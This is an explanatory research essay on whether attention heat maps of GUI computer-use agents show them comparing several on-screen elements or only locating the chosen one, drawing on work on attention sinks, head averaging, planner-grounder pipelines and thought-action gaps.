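# Whether a GUI agent's attention shows it weighing several elements or only the one it has chosen

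## How a computer-use agent turns a screenshot into a click

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, menus and buttons that a person would use. It receives a screenshot and an instruction and returns an action, most often a click at some point on the screen. The agent uses a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text together and writes text. A mechanism in the network called attention sets how much each part of the input contributes to each step of the computation. Researchers can draw those contributions over the screenshot as a heat map, and papers on GUI agents often include these maps to explain a click.

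Suppose a text editor has neighbouring "Save" and "Save As" buttons, and an agent is told to "keep the old version and store this one under a new name". Each button is an element, meaning a part of the interface that a user can act on. Both are also candidates, meaning elements that plausibly fit the instruction. The agent clicks "Save As", and the attention heat map highlights both buttons, "Save As" more strongly. The model may have been comparing the two. Or it may have already chosen "Save As" and been retrieving that button's position, with some attention also falling on the neighbouring button. A map with a single bright spot would be ambiguous too, because the model could have finished comparing the buttons earlier in the computation. How to interpret a map therefore depends largely on where in the model it comes from.

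### From pixels to visual tokens

Neo, Zheng and colleagues describe the usual chain of three components in *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*. A vision encoder divides the screenshot into small square patches and computes a vector of numbers for each. An adapter converts each patch's vector into a visual token, which has the same format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the visual tokens along with the text.

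The area of the image that each visual token covers varies by model. In Qwen3-VL, an open model family that several GUI agents build on, the encoder works on patches of 16 × 16 pixels and the adapter merges them two by two, so one visual token covers 32 × 32 pixels. An image of height h and width w therefore yields ⌈h/32⌉ × ⌈w/32⌉ tokens, according to *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026). A 1920 × 1080 desktop screenshot yields 60 × 34, or 2,040 tokens. For a 2400 × 1080 phone screenshot, the formula gives 2,550, while Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AQuaUI*, put the figure at around 3,000. Google's Gemma 4 instead uses a fixed budget of between 64 and 1,089 tokens for an image of any size.

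A heat map over visual tokens can't show detail finer than the square each token covers. A toolbar icon 24 pixels wide is narrower than one Qwen3-VL square, so the "Save" and "Save As" icons can fall in the same square, and the map then can't show which one the attention is on. Many systems also shrink large screenshots to save memory (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Trifuse*), so each square covers more of the original image.

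A visual token also holds information from outside its own square, because the encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives it. Neo and colleagues stress that the content of an object ends up spread redundantly over many tokens. Attention weight on the patch where "Save" sits is therefore not quite the same as weight on information about "Save". The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how visual detail in that model arrives in stages, with features from three depths of the encoder entering the first three layers of the language model separately.

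Visual tokens also carry their row and column, and the model needs both to locate a patch on the screen. Chauhan and Ilyasov (2026) discovered this by accident in *Decoupling What from Where*, when a software bug made their model, Qwen2-VL-2B, number the image tokens in a single sequence and its accuracy in locating actions dropped by nine points.

### Prefill and the attention formula

The language model first processes its entire input in one pass, called the prefill. *What Happens Before Decoding?* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the order of the input as system prompt, then visual tokens, then instruction. This sequence passes through a stack of layers (36 in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL), and each layer updates the vector at every position with information that attention gathers from other positions.

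The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each position produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the model multiplies the query of i with the key of every position j that i may draw on, which gives one score per pair. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, because large scores would push the softmax into a range where training barely works. The softmax then turns the scores into shares:

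aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position i gives to position j. It lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for each query add up to 1. Position i then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose there were only three visual tokens, with scaled scores of 2 for "Save As", 1 for "Save" and 0 for a blank margin. Their attention weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Even the margin gets some weight, because an exponential is never zero. The rival button would therefore get some weight whether or not the model was comparing the two, and only the size of that weight, or its effect on the output, could be evidence of a comparison. In a real prompt, the screenshot also shares the total weight of 1 with the text. A heat map usually shows only the image's part and scales the colours to the largest value in it, so a bright spot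 can represent a small share of the total.

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, because the model masks later ones by setting their attention scores to minus infinity. When the screenshot comes before the instruction, the visual tokens can't draw on the instruction, so the vectors for "Save" and "Save As" are the same whether the user wants to overwrite the file or copy it. The model can match buttons to the request only at the instruction tokens or later, which is why researchers read attention from there.

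### From thousands of maps to one picture

The query position is the position whose attention one reads. Lin and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the entire input and is about to write its answer. A single query position has many attention maps, because each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The original transformer had eight heads in each layer. Vaswani and colleagues explain that they used several because a single head has to average, which keeps it from drawing on different kinds of information at different positions.

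The common recipe for a heat map puts that averaging back. For L layers with H heads each and a query position q, the brightness of patch j is

M(j) = (1 / LH) Σ a⁽ˡ,ʰ⁾(q, j)

with the sum running over all layers l and heads h. Lin and colleagues build their maps in this way. The result is easy to look at and hard to interpret. If half the heads put all their weight on "Save" and the other half on "Save As", the picture is the same as if every head had split its weight evenly. If the early layers attend to both buttons and the late layers to one, the picture shows a lopsided pair and no trace of the order.

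Only a few attention heads seem to locate the object in an image. On photographs, *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) compares attention averaged over all heads with attention averaged over just twenty heads that carry visual retrieval. Both maps concentrate on the right object, but most of that concentration disappears when only the remaining heads are averaged. The all-heads map therefore largely reflects a few heads, diluted by the rest. Ma and colleagues apply this idea to GUIs by discarding heads with diffuse attention. For each head, they divide the attention weight into connected regions of the screen, compute the spatial entropy H = −Σ R log R, where R is each region's share of the weight, and keep the heads with the lowest entropy.

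This filter is sensible for finding the target, the element the benchmark counts as correct, but it is a poor basis for asking whether the model weighed alternatives. A head with all its weight in one region scores 0, while a head that divides its weight equally between "Save" and "Save As" scores 0.69 and is more likely to be filtered out. Because the filter tends to keep maps with one peak, a single peak in the filtered map is weak evidence that the model considered only one element.

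### Writing the click

After prefill, the model begins decoding, writing its output one token at a time. The keys and values from prefill stay in memory, in the KV cache, and each new token depends on them and on the tokens already written. In most agents the click is ordinary text. UI-TARS 1.5, an agent model from ByteDance, writes a line of reasoning and then a function call with coordinates such as (154, 154), and Neo and colleagues note that each digit is a separate token. Qwen3-VL scales positions to a range from 0 to 1,000 regardless of screen size, and Chauhan and Ilyasov train their model on integers from 0 to 999. On a display 1,920 pixels wide, one step on either scale is about two pixels.

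If "Save" is at x = 512 and "Save As" is at x = 548, both coordinates begin with 5, so the output doesn't show which button the model chose until the second digit. If the toolbar were slightly further left, with the buttons at 498 and 534, the first digit would show it. When the choice becomes visible in the output therefore depends on the layout, and the model may have made the choice well before then.

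Each token the model writes is also a new query position with its own set of attention maps. *MVP* (2025), a method that crops promising regions of a screenshot for a second look, compares maps from four sources: the instruction tokens, the first generated token, the comma inside "(x, y)" and the final token. The comma works best, with the target inside the selected crops 83.4% of the time. But at the comma the model has already written x and has only y left to predict, so this map is unlikely to show an open choice between two buttons side by side.

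### Three designs

Agents divide the work differently, and the same heat map means different things in each.

Some systems pair a planner with a separate grounder. The planner writes what to do next, and the grounder converts the description of an element into a place on the screen. In SeeAct-V, presented in *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (2024), a general multimodal model writes the plan and a specialised model returns the coordinates. The grounder GTA1 is prompted to act as an expert "UI element locator" and return a single point matching the user's description of an element (*GUI-Perturbed*, 2026, reproduces the prompt). If the planner has written "click the Save As button", it has already made the functional choice (which element would serve the user's goal), and the grounder makes only the referential one (which element on the screen fits the description). Locating the element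 is still difficult enough that the choice of grounder can affect how many tasks a system completes. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, trained a family of grounders named Jedi, and general models that used them went from 5% to 27% on OSWorld, a test of complete desktop tasks.

A native agent is a single model that writes both the reasoning and the click. *UI-TARS* (2025) traces the move from modular frameworks to this kind of model. The prompt for UI-TARS 1.5 specifies a "Thought", containing a small plan and a one-sentence summary of the next action, followed by the action. A variant omits the thought. This matters when interpreting attention, because a thought may already name the target, such as "Save As", before the model starts writing coordinates. If there is no thought, the model has to choose both the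 element and the coordinates internally, without any intermediate text.

The remaining design uses an attention map as its output and reads the click directly from it. *GUI-Actor* (2025) puts a special token where the coordinates would go and trains an added attention module to spread that token's attention over the patches of the correct element. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) trains the model's existing attention heads to do the same.

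### What the benchmarks ask for

Four datasets supply much of the evidence on these agents, and their instructions differ in how much they leave to the model.

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find very small targets on large screens, using 1,581 instructions from 23 mostly professional applications. The average target takes up 0.07% of the screenshot, or fewer than six Qwen3-VL tokens on a 3840 × 2160 display. The instructions are short phrases that can name an operation without naming the control, such as "delete file or folder". Reviewers reworked ambiguous instructions until each had only one possible target.

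OSWorld-G, from Xie and colleagues, tests text matching, icon recognition, layout understanding and fine manipulation on 564 desktop samples. Most of its instructions name the element ("Click on Ellipse icon"), and each has a second wording that doesn't require knowing the software. In 54 cases, the requested element is not on the screen, and the correct response is to refuse.

*UI-Vision* (Nayak, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find elements in 83 desktop applications by name, by function or by position relative to a neighbour. For an element named "Save Button", the functional query is "Save the current document or data". This query describes one button, even though it sounds like a goal. For each functional query, the element was picked first, then OpenAI's model GPT-4o described what it does and human reviewers checked the wording. Models seem to treat these queries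 as descriptions of a single element too. In tests by Lin and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 38.2% on names and 39.9% on functions, but only 19.3% on spatial queries.

*Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests whole tasks on phones, with 715,000 recorded episodes averaging 6.5 steps. Its instructions are goals or questions, such as "turn on airplane mode" or "Is it going to rain tomorrow?" The first screen may have no button that matches those words, so the model has to work out which element would help before it can locate it.

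## What deliberation would look like in an attention map

Deliberation here means that the model represents two or more candidate elements and that comparing them affects which one it clicks. It ends at commitment, the point in the computation after which the chosen element no longer changes. An attention map shows neither deliberation nor commitment directly. A map that highlights both "Save" and "Save As" is not enough to show deliberation, because quite different processes can also spread attention across the screen.

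### Why the weight might spread

The map might come from a real comparison. In that case, the last token of the prompt gathers information from both buttons, later computation favours "Save As" because only that button keeps the old version, and the agent clicks it. Lin and colleagues interpret scattered attention during prefill similarly, as a set of candidate regions.

A model can also attend to several places without comparing them. *Zoom to Essence* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "clear the search", where the right element is a small × beside the search bar. A model may attend to a recycle-bin icon elsewhere on the screen because it matches the word "clear". Even a model that finds the × may also attend to the search bar, because "search" refers to it as a landmark, and the map would then have two bright spots with only one candidate between them. A model that recognises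 none of the icons in a toolbar may spread its attention thinly over all of them.

Attention can also look spread out because of how it is measured. A map that averages many heads can have two peaks even when no single head does. Some patches, called attention sinks, also draw attention whatever the task, and they can be the brightest in the map.

Once the model has settled on "Save As", the map should instead peak at that button, even if it is the wrong one, because the model still needs its position to write the coordinates. Some weight will still reach "Save", because the two buttons look alike and probably have similar keys, so a map can be spread out without deliberation. A single peak doesn't prove that the choice is over either, because a model could deliberate by attending to "Save" in one layer and to "Save As" three layers later, and each layer's map would have one peak.

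### Measuring the spread

Researchers summarise attention maps with a few numbers. In the formulas below, aⱼ is the attention weight on patch j, rescaled so that the weights on the image add up to 1, and pⱼ is that patch's position.

- The centroid is the weighted average position, μ = Σ aⱼpⱼ. Lin and colleagues divide its distance from the centre of the target by the screen's diagonal and use the result as a measure of error.
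- The spatial variance is the weighted average squared distance from the centroid, σ² = Σ aⱼ‖pⱼ − μ‖². It is high when the weight lies far apart.
- The entropy is H = −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ, in units called nats. It is high when many patches share the weight evenly, wherever they are.
- The attention mass of an element is the sum of the weights on its patches. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *V2P*, use the complement, the total weight on patches that don't touch the target.
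- Top-k recall is the share of test screenshots in which the target lies in one of the k strongest regions of the map. *One Forward Beats Two* (2026) gives a way to find such regions: take the heat map from one middle layer, group its patches into connected regions, keep the k highest-scoring ones and draw the smallest rectangle around each.

A one-dimensional screen shows how these measures can give different results. Positions run from 0 to 1, with "Save" at 0.1 and "Save As" at 0.9. Map A has all its weight at 0.1. Map B has half at 0.1 and half at 0.9. Map C has its weight spread evenly over the nine points from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

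| Map | Centroid | Variance | Entropy (nats) | Mass on "Save" | Mass on "Save As" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.067 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Maps B and C have the same centroid, and in map B it lies in the empty space between the buttons. If "Save As" is the target, B's centroid is off by 0.4 even though half the weight is on that button. A large centroid error can therefore mean that the model attended to the wrong place, or that it attended to both the right place and another.

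Variance and entropy rank maps B and C in opposite orders. B has the higher variance because its weight sits at the extremes (0.4² = 0.16), and C has the higher entropy because nine points share the weight (ln 9 = 2.20, against ln 2 = 0.69). Neither number alone is enough to identify two candidates. Variance also depends on the layout. In the earlier toolbar, the buttons were at 512 and 548 on a scale of 1,000, so an even split between them has a variance of only 0.018², or about 0.0003, roughly 200 times smaller than that of map C, which favours no button. A drop in variance can show that attention has moved from the whole screen to one toolbar, but variance can easily miss a choice between two neighbouring buttons within that toolbar.

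Attention mass separates the three maps, but only if the researcher knows where the elements are. Suppose the nine points of map C all lie inside one wide search bar. The centroid, variance and entropy stay the same, but the map now shows a single element with a mass of 1. Chen and colleagues found maps like this, with attention spread evenly over the whole target. Ma and colleagues' spatial entropy has the opposite weakness because it counts connected regions instead of patches. Nine adjoining patches can merge into one region and score 0, like map A, whether they cover one search bar or nine separate buttons.

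Top-k recall is the easiest measure to overinterpret. Map B counts as a success at k = 2 whichever button is the target, but this doesn't show that the model had narrowed the choice to two. Success only requires the target to be among the k regions, so the other region could be a rival button, a logo or a blank corner. Recall also rises with k by construction, so it supports the comparison account only if the other regions contain plausible rivals more often than expected by chance.

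### Two heads that never compare

Map B could be the average of two heads that each put all their weight on a different button, or of two heads that each split their weight evenly between the two buttons. It therefore can't show whether any one head attends to both buttons, let alone compares them.

Computing each head's entropy before averaging distinguishes heads that each attend to one button from heads that split their weight evenly between two buttons. In the first case, each head has an entropy of 0 but their average has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so all of the spread comes from differences between heads. In the second, each head has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the same as their average, so the spread is within each head.

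Even this doesn't settle whether the model compares the buttons. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so two heads that each attend to one button can give later layers the information they need to compare them. A single head that attends to both buttons only blends their value vectors, without working out which button fits the instruction better.

Averaging over the words of the instruction creates the same ambiguity. In "clear the search", one word may attend to the × and another to the search bar, so the average peaks at both.

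Heads differ a great deal in GUI models. Ma and colleagues show all 16 heads of one layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a screenshot, and only a few of them align with the target. On ScreenSpot, an easier benchmark related to ScreenSpot-Pro, the map averaged over all heads located the right element in 10.2% of cases, while a map from six selected heads did so in 58.5%. *GUI-AIMA*, whose model learns to point with its attention, reports a smaller difference. Keeping only the 30% of heads with the highest weights left accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro nearly unchanged at 53.5%, while keeping only the lowest 30% reduced it to 38.1%. In a model that hasn't been trained to point with its attention, most of what an all-heads map shows has little to do with finding the element, so the map's spread is poor evidence of how the model chose.

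### Patches that attract attention whatever the task

An attention head's weights must add up to 1 even when no token is useful. In language models, the surplus weight tends to go to a few tokens with little content, such as the start-of-text marker or a comma. These tokens, called sinks, have value vectors close to zero, so a large weight on them adds almost nothing to the head's output.

Image patches can also act as attention sinks. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, the same few patches received high attention whether the model was processing the word "knife" or "cup". Most of these patches were in the background. When the researchers blocked attention to them, the model performed about as well as before, whereas blocking the same number of random patches lowered its performance considerably. But when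 they moved the sinks' attention weight to other patches in every head, the model could no longer produce answers. It may need the sinks as a harmless place to put the attention weight of heads that have nothing to contribute.

Sinks can take up most of a model's attention within an image. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, tested ten vision-language models on photographs with questions about small objects. They counted a patch as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times an even share of the image's attention. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that GUI agents build on, had about four sinks per image. These sinks received 66% of the attention within the image in the layer where they were strongest.

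Zhang and colleagues traced the cause to the keys. A patch becomes a sink when its key points in the same direction as the key of the text's sink token, so that almost any query gives it a high score. They also created sinks by giving eight random patches the text sink's key, and those patches then received between 91% and 97% of the attention within the image. A patch can therefore be very bright for reasons unrelated to what it depicts.

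They then edited the keys of the real sinks to remove this pull. In Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy stayed at 73%, and 99% of the answers did not change. However, the brightest patch in the map, which was never on the object in question before the edit, was on it in 47% of images afterwards. This was because the sinks no longer outranked the object, which had not gained any attention itself. Most of the freed weight had gone back to the text.

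To put these numbers on the line from before, suppose the only element a model attends to is "Save As" at 0.9, but a sink in an empty corner at 0.1 takes 66% of the weight. The centroid is 0.37, the variance 0.14 and the entropy 0.64 nats. The variance and entropy are close to those of map B, so someone who had only these numbers could conclude that the model was weighing two buttons. The attention mass would reveal the error, because 66% of the weight lies on no element.

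How far this applies to GUI maps is uncertain. The 66% comes from one layer and from photographs, and screenshots, with their large blank areas, may have more sinks or fewer. Models also vary a lot, with sinks holding 12% of the attention within the image in Qwen3-VL-2B and 2% in InternVL3-8B.

Removing every sink from a map would also be a mistake. Gemma 4 does use the content of its image sinks, and removing them changed its output. Zhang and colleagues explain that most of its layers can attend only to a limited stretch of the input and can't reach the text's sink token, so image patches take its place. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, found another kind of sink in LLaVA-7B, which originates in the vision encoder and carries a rough summary of the image. When they translated such tokens from pictures of cats into words, the words were strongly associated with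 cats. These sinks improved answers to questions about the whole scene but worsened answers to questions about details. Clicking a small icon depends on details, so this kind of sink probably helps little there, though attention to it can still give the model information about the overall image.

Sinks also make the choice of layer important. In *SAGE*, Song and Yoo (2026) asked models different questions about the same image and compared the attention maps layer by layer. In one example, the middle layers attended to a menu board when the question was about the price of an espresso, and to a clock when it was about the time. The early and final layers attended to nearly the same patches for every question. If GUI agents behave the same way, a final-layer map reveals little about the choice, and an average over all layers mixes the useful layers with ones that barely change with the question.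 But the useful layers may be different in a model trained to point. *GUI-AIMA* gives high weights to heads in several late layers as well as middle ones.

### The same pattern, read as distraction

Dispersed attention can be interpreted as distraction as well as deliberation. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning, Reasoning, Refinement*, built the agent CogniGUI on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and added a component called SPOT, which scores the elements on the screen for relevance and passes a shortlist to the model. To study SPOT's effect, they took attention from the output tokens to the image in the final layers, averaged it over all heads, enlarged it to the size of the screenshot and smoothed it. Without SPOT, the attention in their examples is dispersed, and they write that irrelevant text and decoration often distract the model. With SPOT, it is concentrated on relevant buttons and text.

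Lin and colleagues interpret dispersed attention as a set of candidates, while Wei and colleagues treat it as a fault. Both could be right, since one study measures attention at the end of the prompt and the other at the output tokens, when the model may already have chosen. But the CogniGUI maps are weak evidence for distraction. They are example images, with no measure of how much attention falls on plausible alternatives and how much on decoration. They average all heads, which worked poorly for locating elements in the same base model, and they come from the final layers, where Song and Yoo found that attention in other models went mostly to fixed patches. Smoothing also spreads each peak over its surroundings.

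SPOT improved accuracy on ScreenSpot's desktop icons from 71.4% to 82.1%. The gain fits both the distraction account and the view that the model had been comparing elements. The shortlist removes many options before the model sees the prompt, so a model that compares elements would have fewer to compare, and its attention should narrow. Wei and colleagues call a later stage of their system deliberative, but they describe comparing whole sampled attempts during training, which doesn't show that the model compares buttons within a single pass.

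Chen and colleagues also treat attention outside the target as a fault, which they call "attention leakage". They note that it is especially common when other patches look similar to the target. But a button that looks like the target is also a plausible choice, and a model weighing both could produce the same map.

### What each account predicts

A researcher can test these accounts against each other by changing the instruction, editing the screenshot and blocking parts of the attention. In the table, the agent starts with the instruction that calls for "Save As".

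| Account | Where the weight falls | When the instruction becomes "overwrite this file" | When the researcher intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | On both buttons, before commitment | Both stay bright, but the balance and the click move to "Save" | Making "Save" a better or worse fit changes the click or its probability |
| Distraction or uncertainty | On conspicuous or word-matching elements, or thinly over many | The extra weight follows the wording, or stays on conspicuous elements | A useless but conspicuous element has as much effect as "Save" |
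| Averaging | On one button in each separate map | Some heads may stay on the same button | Separating the heads, layers and words removes the spread |
| Attention sinks | On a few patches, usually blank | The same patches stay bright | Blocking those patches rarely changes the click |
| Lookup after the choice | On the chosen element, even if it is wrong | The peak moves with the click | Blocking "Save" from that point on leaves the click unchanged |

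A change in the map alone can't confirm the comparison account, because softmax weights sum to 1, so changing one patch's score changes the weights of the others. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, "Save As" had a weight of 0.67. If "Save" disappears from the screen, that weight rises to 0.88, even though the score for "Save As" is the same and nothing else in the model has compared the buttons. Only a change in the click or its probability would show that "Save" affected the choice. Close choices are the best ones to test, because a small change to "Save" should alter the click more often in them than in clear choices.

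Under the comparison account, blocking attention to "Save" should affect some clicks if done in early layers, but none if done after the agent has committed. The layer or token at which the effect disappears would then mark the commitment. If the agent first writes a thought that names "Save As", it should commit before it writes the coordinates. The attention map at the coordinates should then follow the written name, so if a researcher replaces "Save As" with "Save" in the thought, both the peak and the click should move to "Save".

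## What the planner settles before the element is located

To click the right button, an agent has to make a functional choice (which element would serve the user's goal) and a referential choice (which element fits the description), and it can get either one wrong. It can describe the wrong button and click it accurately, or describe the right button but click its neighbour. Most attention maps come from the stage where a model turns words into a position, so they can show the functional choice being made only if the agent hasn't already made it by then.

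Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, measured the two choices separately. Their agent, SeeAct, had OpenAI's model GPT-4V look at a web page and describe the next action. For the task "Rent a truck with the lowest rate", the description was to click the "Find Your Truck" button. In one condition, people read the descriptions and carried out the intended actions, so GPT-4V did not make the referential choice. Between 62% and 65% of steps were correct. When GPT-4V had to pick the element itself from a text list, between 33% and 42% were correct.中Having it make the referential choice therefore lowered accuracy by 20 to 32 percentage points. Most of the remaining errors were in the descriptions, although some of these may have been workable routes that differed from the recorded solution.

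### One click through a planner and a grounder

In the SeeAct-V pipeline, the planner receives the user's request and the screenshot, then writes an instruction such as "click the blue Save button". The grounder, a model called UGround, receives the screenshot and the fixed question "In the screenshot, what are the pixel element coordinates corresponding to {Description}?", with "the blue Save button" replacing the placeholder. UGround then outputs a pair of coordinates.

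UGround's input doesn't include the user's request. If the planner mistakenly chooses "Save" when the user wanted to keep the old version, UGround receives the same input as it would if the user had wanted to overwrite the file. Its attention weights are therefore the same in every head and layer, so no attention map of UGround can distinguish the two cases. The map may show a sharp peak on "Save", and the click may land in the middle of the button, even when it overwrites the version the user wanted to keep.

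*Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* examined 60 failures from each part of three benchmarks. Planning errors outnumbered grounding errors on all three, and in the most common planning error, the planner accurately described the wrong element.

The grounder's attention map can still show competition between elements that fit the planner's description. If "Save" and "Save As" are both blue, "the blue Save button" fits one of them well and the other fairly well, and UGround has to select one. Some of the planner's descriptions were so vague that even human evaluators couldn't tell which element was meant. With such a description, two bright spots on the map could come from a real comparison, though only of how well each element fits the words. *GUI-Actor* makes use of such competition by taking several candidate regions from its attention map and having a separate verifier pick one.

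But a model that sees several possible targets doesn't necessarily compare them. Zheng and colleagues describe pages with several identical "Schedule" buttons, where GPT-4V tended to take the first option on its list that seemed to fit. The planner can also rule out similar elements in advance. In one of their prompts, they tell the model to write a more precise description if it sees several elements similar to its target. On a shopping page, "hollow heart button" might fit every product, while "the heart button under the Pokémon shirt" fits only one. A single peak in the grounder's map may then result from the planner's careful wording.

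How much the planner settles also depends on the kind of description it writes. The benchmark ScreenSpot includes the instruction "set an alarm for 7:40" for a screen with a list of inactive alarms. A grounder that receives these words directly has to work out which control would set the alarm, so it makes part of the functional choice. UGround's developers tested having a planner first turn each instruction into a description of the element. With GPT-4o as the planner, the original UGround improved from 73.3% to 81.4%, but a later version with 72 billion parameters fell from 89.4% to 84.5%. The stronger grounder seems to have handled these short instructions well by itself, so the planner's mistakes lowered its score more than the planner's descriptions raised it.

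The planner has more to decide in real tasks. On AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks, GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter UGround got 49.8% of steps right when given only the overall goal. When also given an instruction for each step, such as "set the hours to 6", it got 66.2% right. The 16-point difference roughly measures how much depends on deciding what to do next, a decision that a map of the grounder's attention doesn't show.

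### When one model writes both the thought and the click

A native agent writes a thought and then an action. The probability of the pair is

P(thought, action | request, screen) = P(thought | request, screen) × P(action | thought, request, screen)

The last term is why a native agent is harder to interpret than a pipeline. UGround receives only the description, whereas a native agent still has the request in its input when it writes the coordinates. It can follow its thought or go back to the request and click something else. An attention map from the coordinate tokens could therefore reflect a choice about which element serves the request, even if the thought appeared to have settled that choice.

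The usual way to separate the two choices in such an agent is to read its reasoning. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) used another language model to do this for agents running on GPT-5.4-mini. They counted a failure as a grounding error only if the reasoning named the correct target and the click missed it. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, the judge model found grounding errors in 27.5% of cases and cognitive failures, such as a wrong next step, in 82.6%. On WebForge, a set of web tasks, it found grounding errors in 70.0%. An episode can run to 50 steps and receive both labels, so these rates don't show how the two choices relate within a single click.

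Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, compared the thought and the action at each step. They asked whether the action matched the recorded correct one, and whether the action implied by the thought matched it too. This gives two kinds of mismatch:

- An execution gap is a correct thought followed by a wrong action.
- A reasoning gap is a wrong thought followed by a correct action.

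They tested six models on three sets of phone tasks: AITZ, CAGUI (which uses Chinese apps) and AndroidControl. Clicks made up 54% to 72% of the steps, and the rest were actions such as scrolling and typing. Each cell below gives the execution gap and then the reasoning gap, as a percentage of all steps. SFT and DPO are two ways of training the same model.

| Model | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
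|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.7 / 9.4 | 9.1 / 2.6 | 9.2 / 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.5 / 10.6 | 10.4 / 2.4 | 9.2 / 2.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 / 5.1 | 21.8 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 4.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2 / 5.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 | 10.4 / 6.2 |

The execution gap was the larger of the two in 14 of the 18 combinations, and it can account for many of an agent's errors. GUI-Owl-7B got 39% of steps wrong on CAGUI, and more than half of those errors followed a thought counted as correct.

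These rates are less certain than they look, because Dong and colleagues used a model to infer what each thought implied. The model was AgentCPM-GUI-8B, one of the six under test, and it was given the screenshot along with the thought. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators in 77% to 94% of the sampled cases, after the researchers had dropped cases on which the annotators disagreed or couldn't decide. For GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI, where the execution gap was 21.8%, the evaluator was wrong in 21% of the sample. The evaluator also gets 91% of its own actions right on CAGUI. When another model writes a vague thought, the evaluator may identify the right button from the screenshot and count the thought as correct, which would inflate the execution gap. Dong and colleagues instead attribute the large gaps on CAGUI to unfamiliar screens, and both explanations could be true.

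Strict matching creates some reasoning gaps too. In one of the paper's examples, the agent proposes in its thought to tap the back button in the corner of the screen, then presses the phone's back key, which is the recorded answer. This is scored as a wrong thought followed by a correct action, although the agent did more or less what it had said. The effect of model size is also unclear. The paper reports that both gaps shrink as UI-TARS grows from 2 to 72 billion parameters, but it puts the largest model's execution gap on AndroidControl above 10%, higher than the 9.2% in its table for the 7-billion-parameter SFT and DPO versions.

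An execution gap can imply different things about when the model made its choice, depending on where the wrong click lands. Suppose the thought names "Save As". If the click lands on the toolbar's edge just beside that button, the model had probably already made the functional choice and only misjudged the position. If it lands on "Save", the model may have confused two similar buttons while looking for the one it had named. It may also have favoured "Save" all along, with the thought having little influence on the click. In either case, writing the name did not commit the model to "Save As", because it clicked "Save" instead. The execution gap combines all these cases with wrong scrolls and wrong text, so the rates don't show how often each occurs.

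Reasoning gaps are better evidence that a model can click without relying on its written thought, at least where the gaps are not artefacts of matching. Dong and colleagues suggest that some models learned shortcuts from screen to action during training and ignore what they have just written. This could happen even when thought and click agree, since a model could choose "Save As" at the end of the prompt and then write a thought that fits.

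### Does a written list of candidates show comparison?

Some agents list several elements before they reason, which looks like deliberation in plain text. BTL-UI (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL, produces its output in three parts. The "blink" part lists up to five elements related to the instruction, each with its box coordinates and a label for whether it is interactive. The "think" part contains the reasoning, and the "link" part contains the action.

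Some elements on this list may not be candidates for the click, because the prompt specifies elements related to the instruction, and some of those can't be clicked. In one training example, the agent has to find a nearby museum by GPS and then book a ride with Lyft, and the most relevant element is the "Maps & Navigation" app. A Lyft icon on the same screen would also be related to the instruction, but it would belong to a later step, so it wouldn't be a candidate for this click.

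BTL-UI's training doesn't require the model to compare elements. To make the reference lists, Zhang and colleagues had one model extract the elements on the screen and another, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, select the most relevant ones. During reinforcement learning, BTL-UI earns a reward when a box on its list matches a box on the reference list. Only the highest-scoring match counts, so listing four good alternatives alongside the best element earns no more than listing four useless ones. There are separate rewards for the format and the final action, but none of the rewards depends on whether the reasoning discusses more than one element.

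The list helps. On AndroidControl tasks where the agent had only the overall goal, 65.4% of steps succeeded without the list and its reward, 66.6% with one listed element, and steadily more as the list grew, up to 69.2% with five. A list of one leaves nothing to compare, so the initial gain must have another cause. The rest could come from comparison, but a longer list is also more likely to include the target and its coordinates, which the model can then copy. A better test would keep the target on the list and replace a plausible alternative with an irrelevant element. If the alternative mattered, the click or its probability would change.

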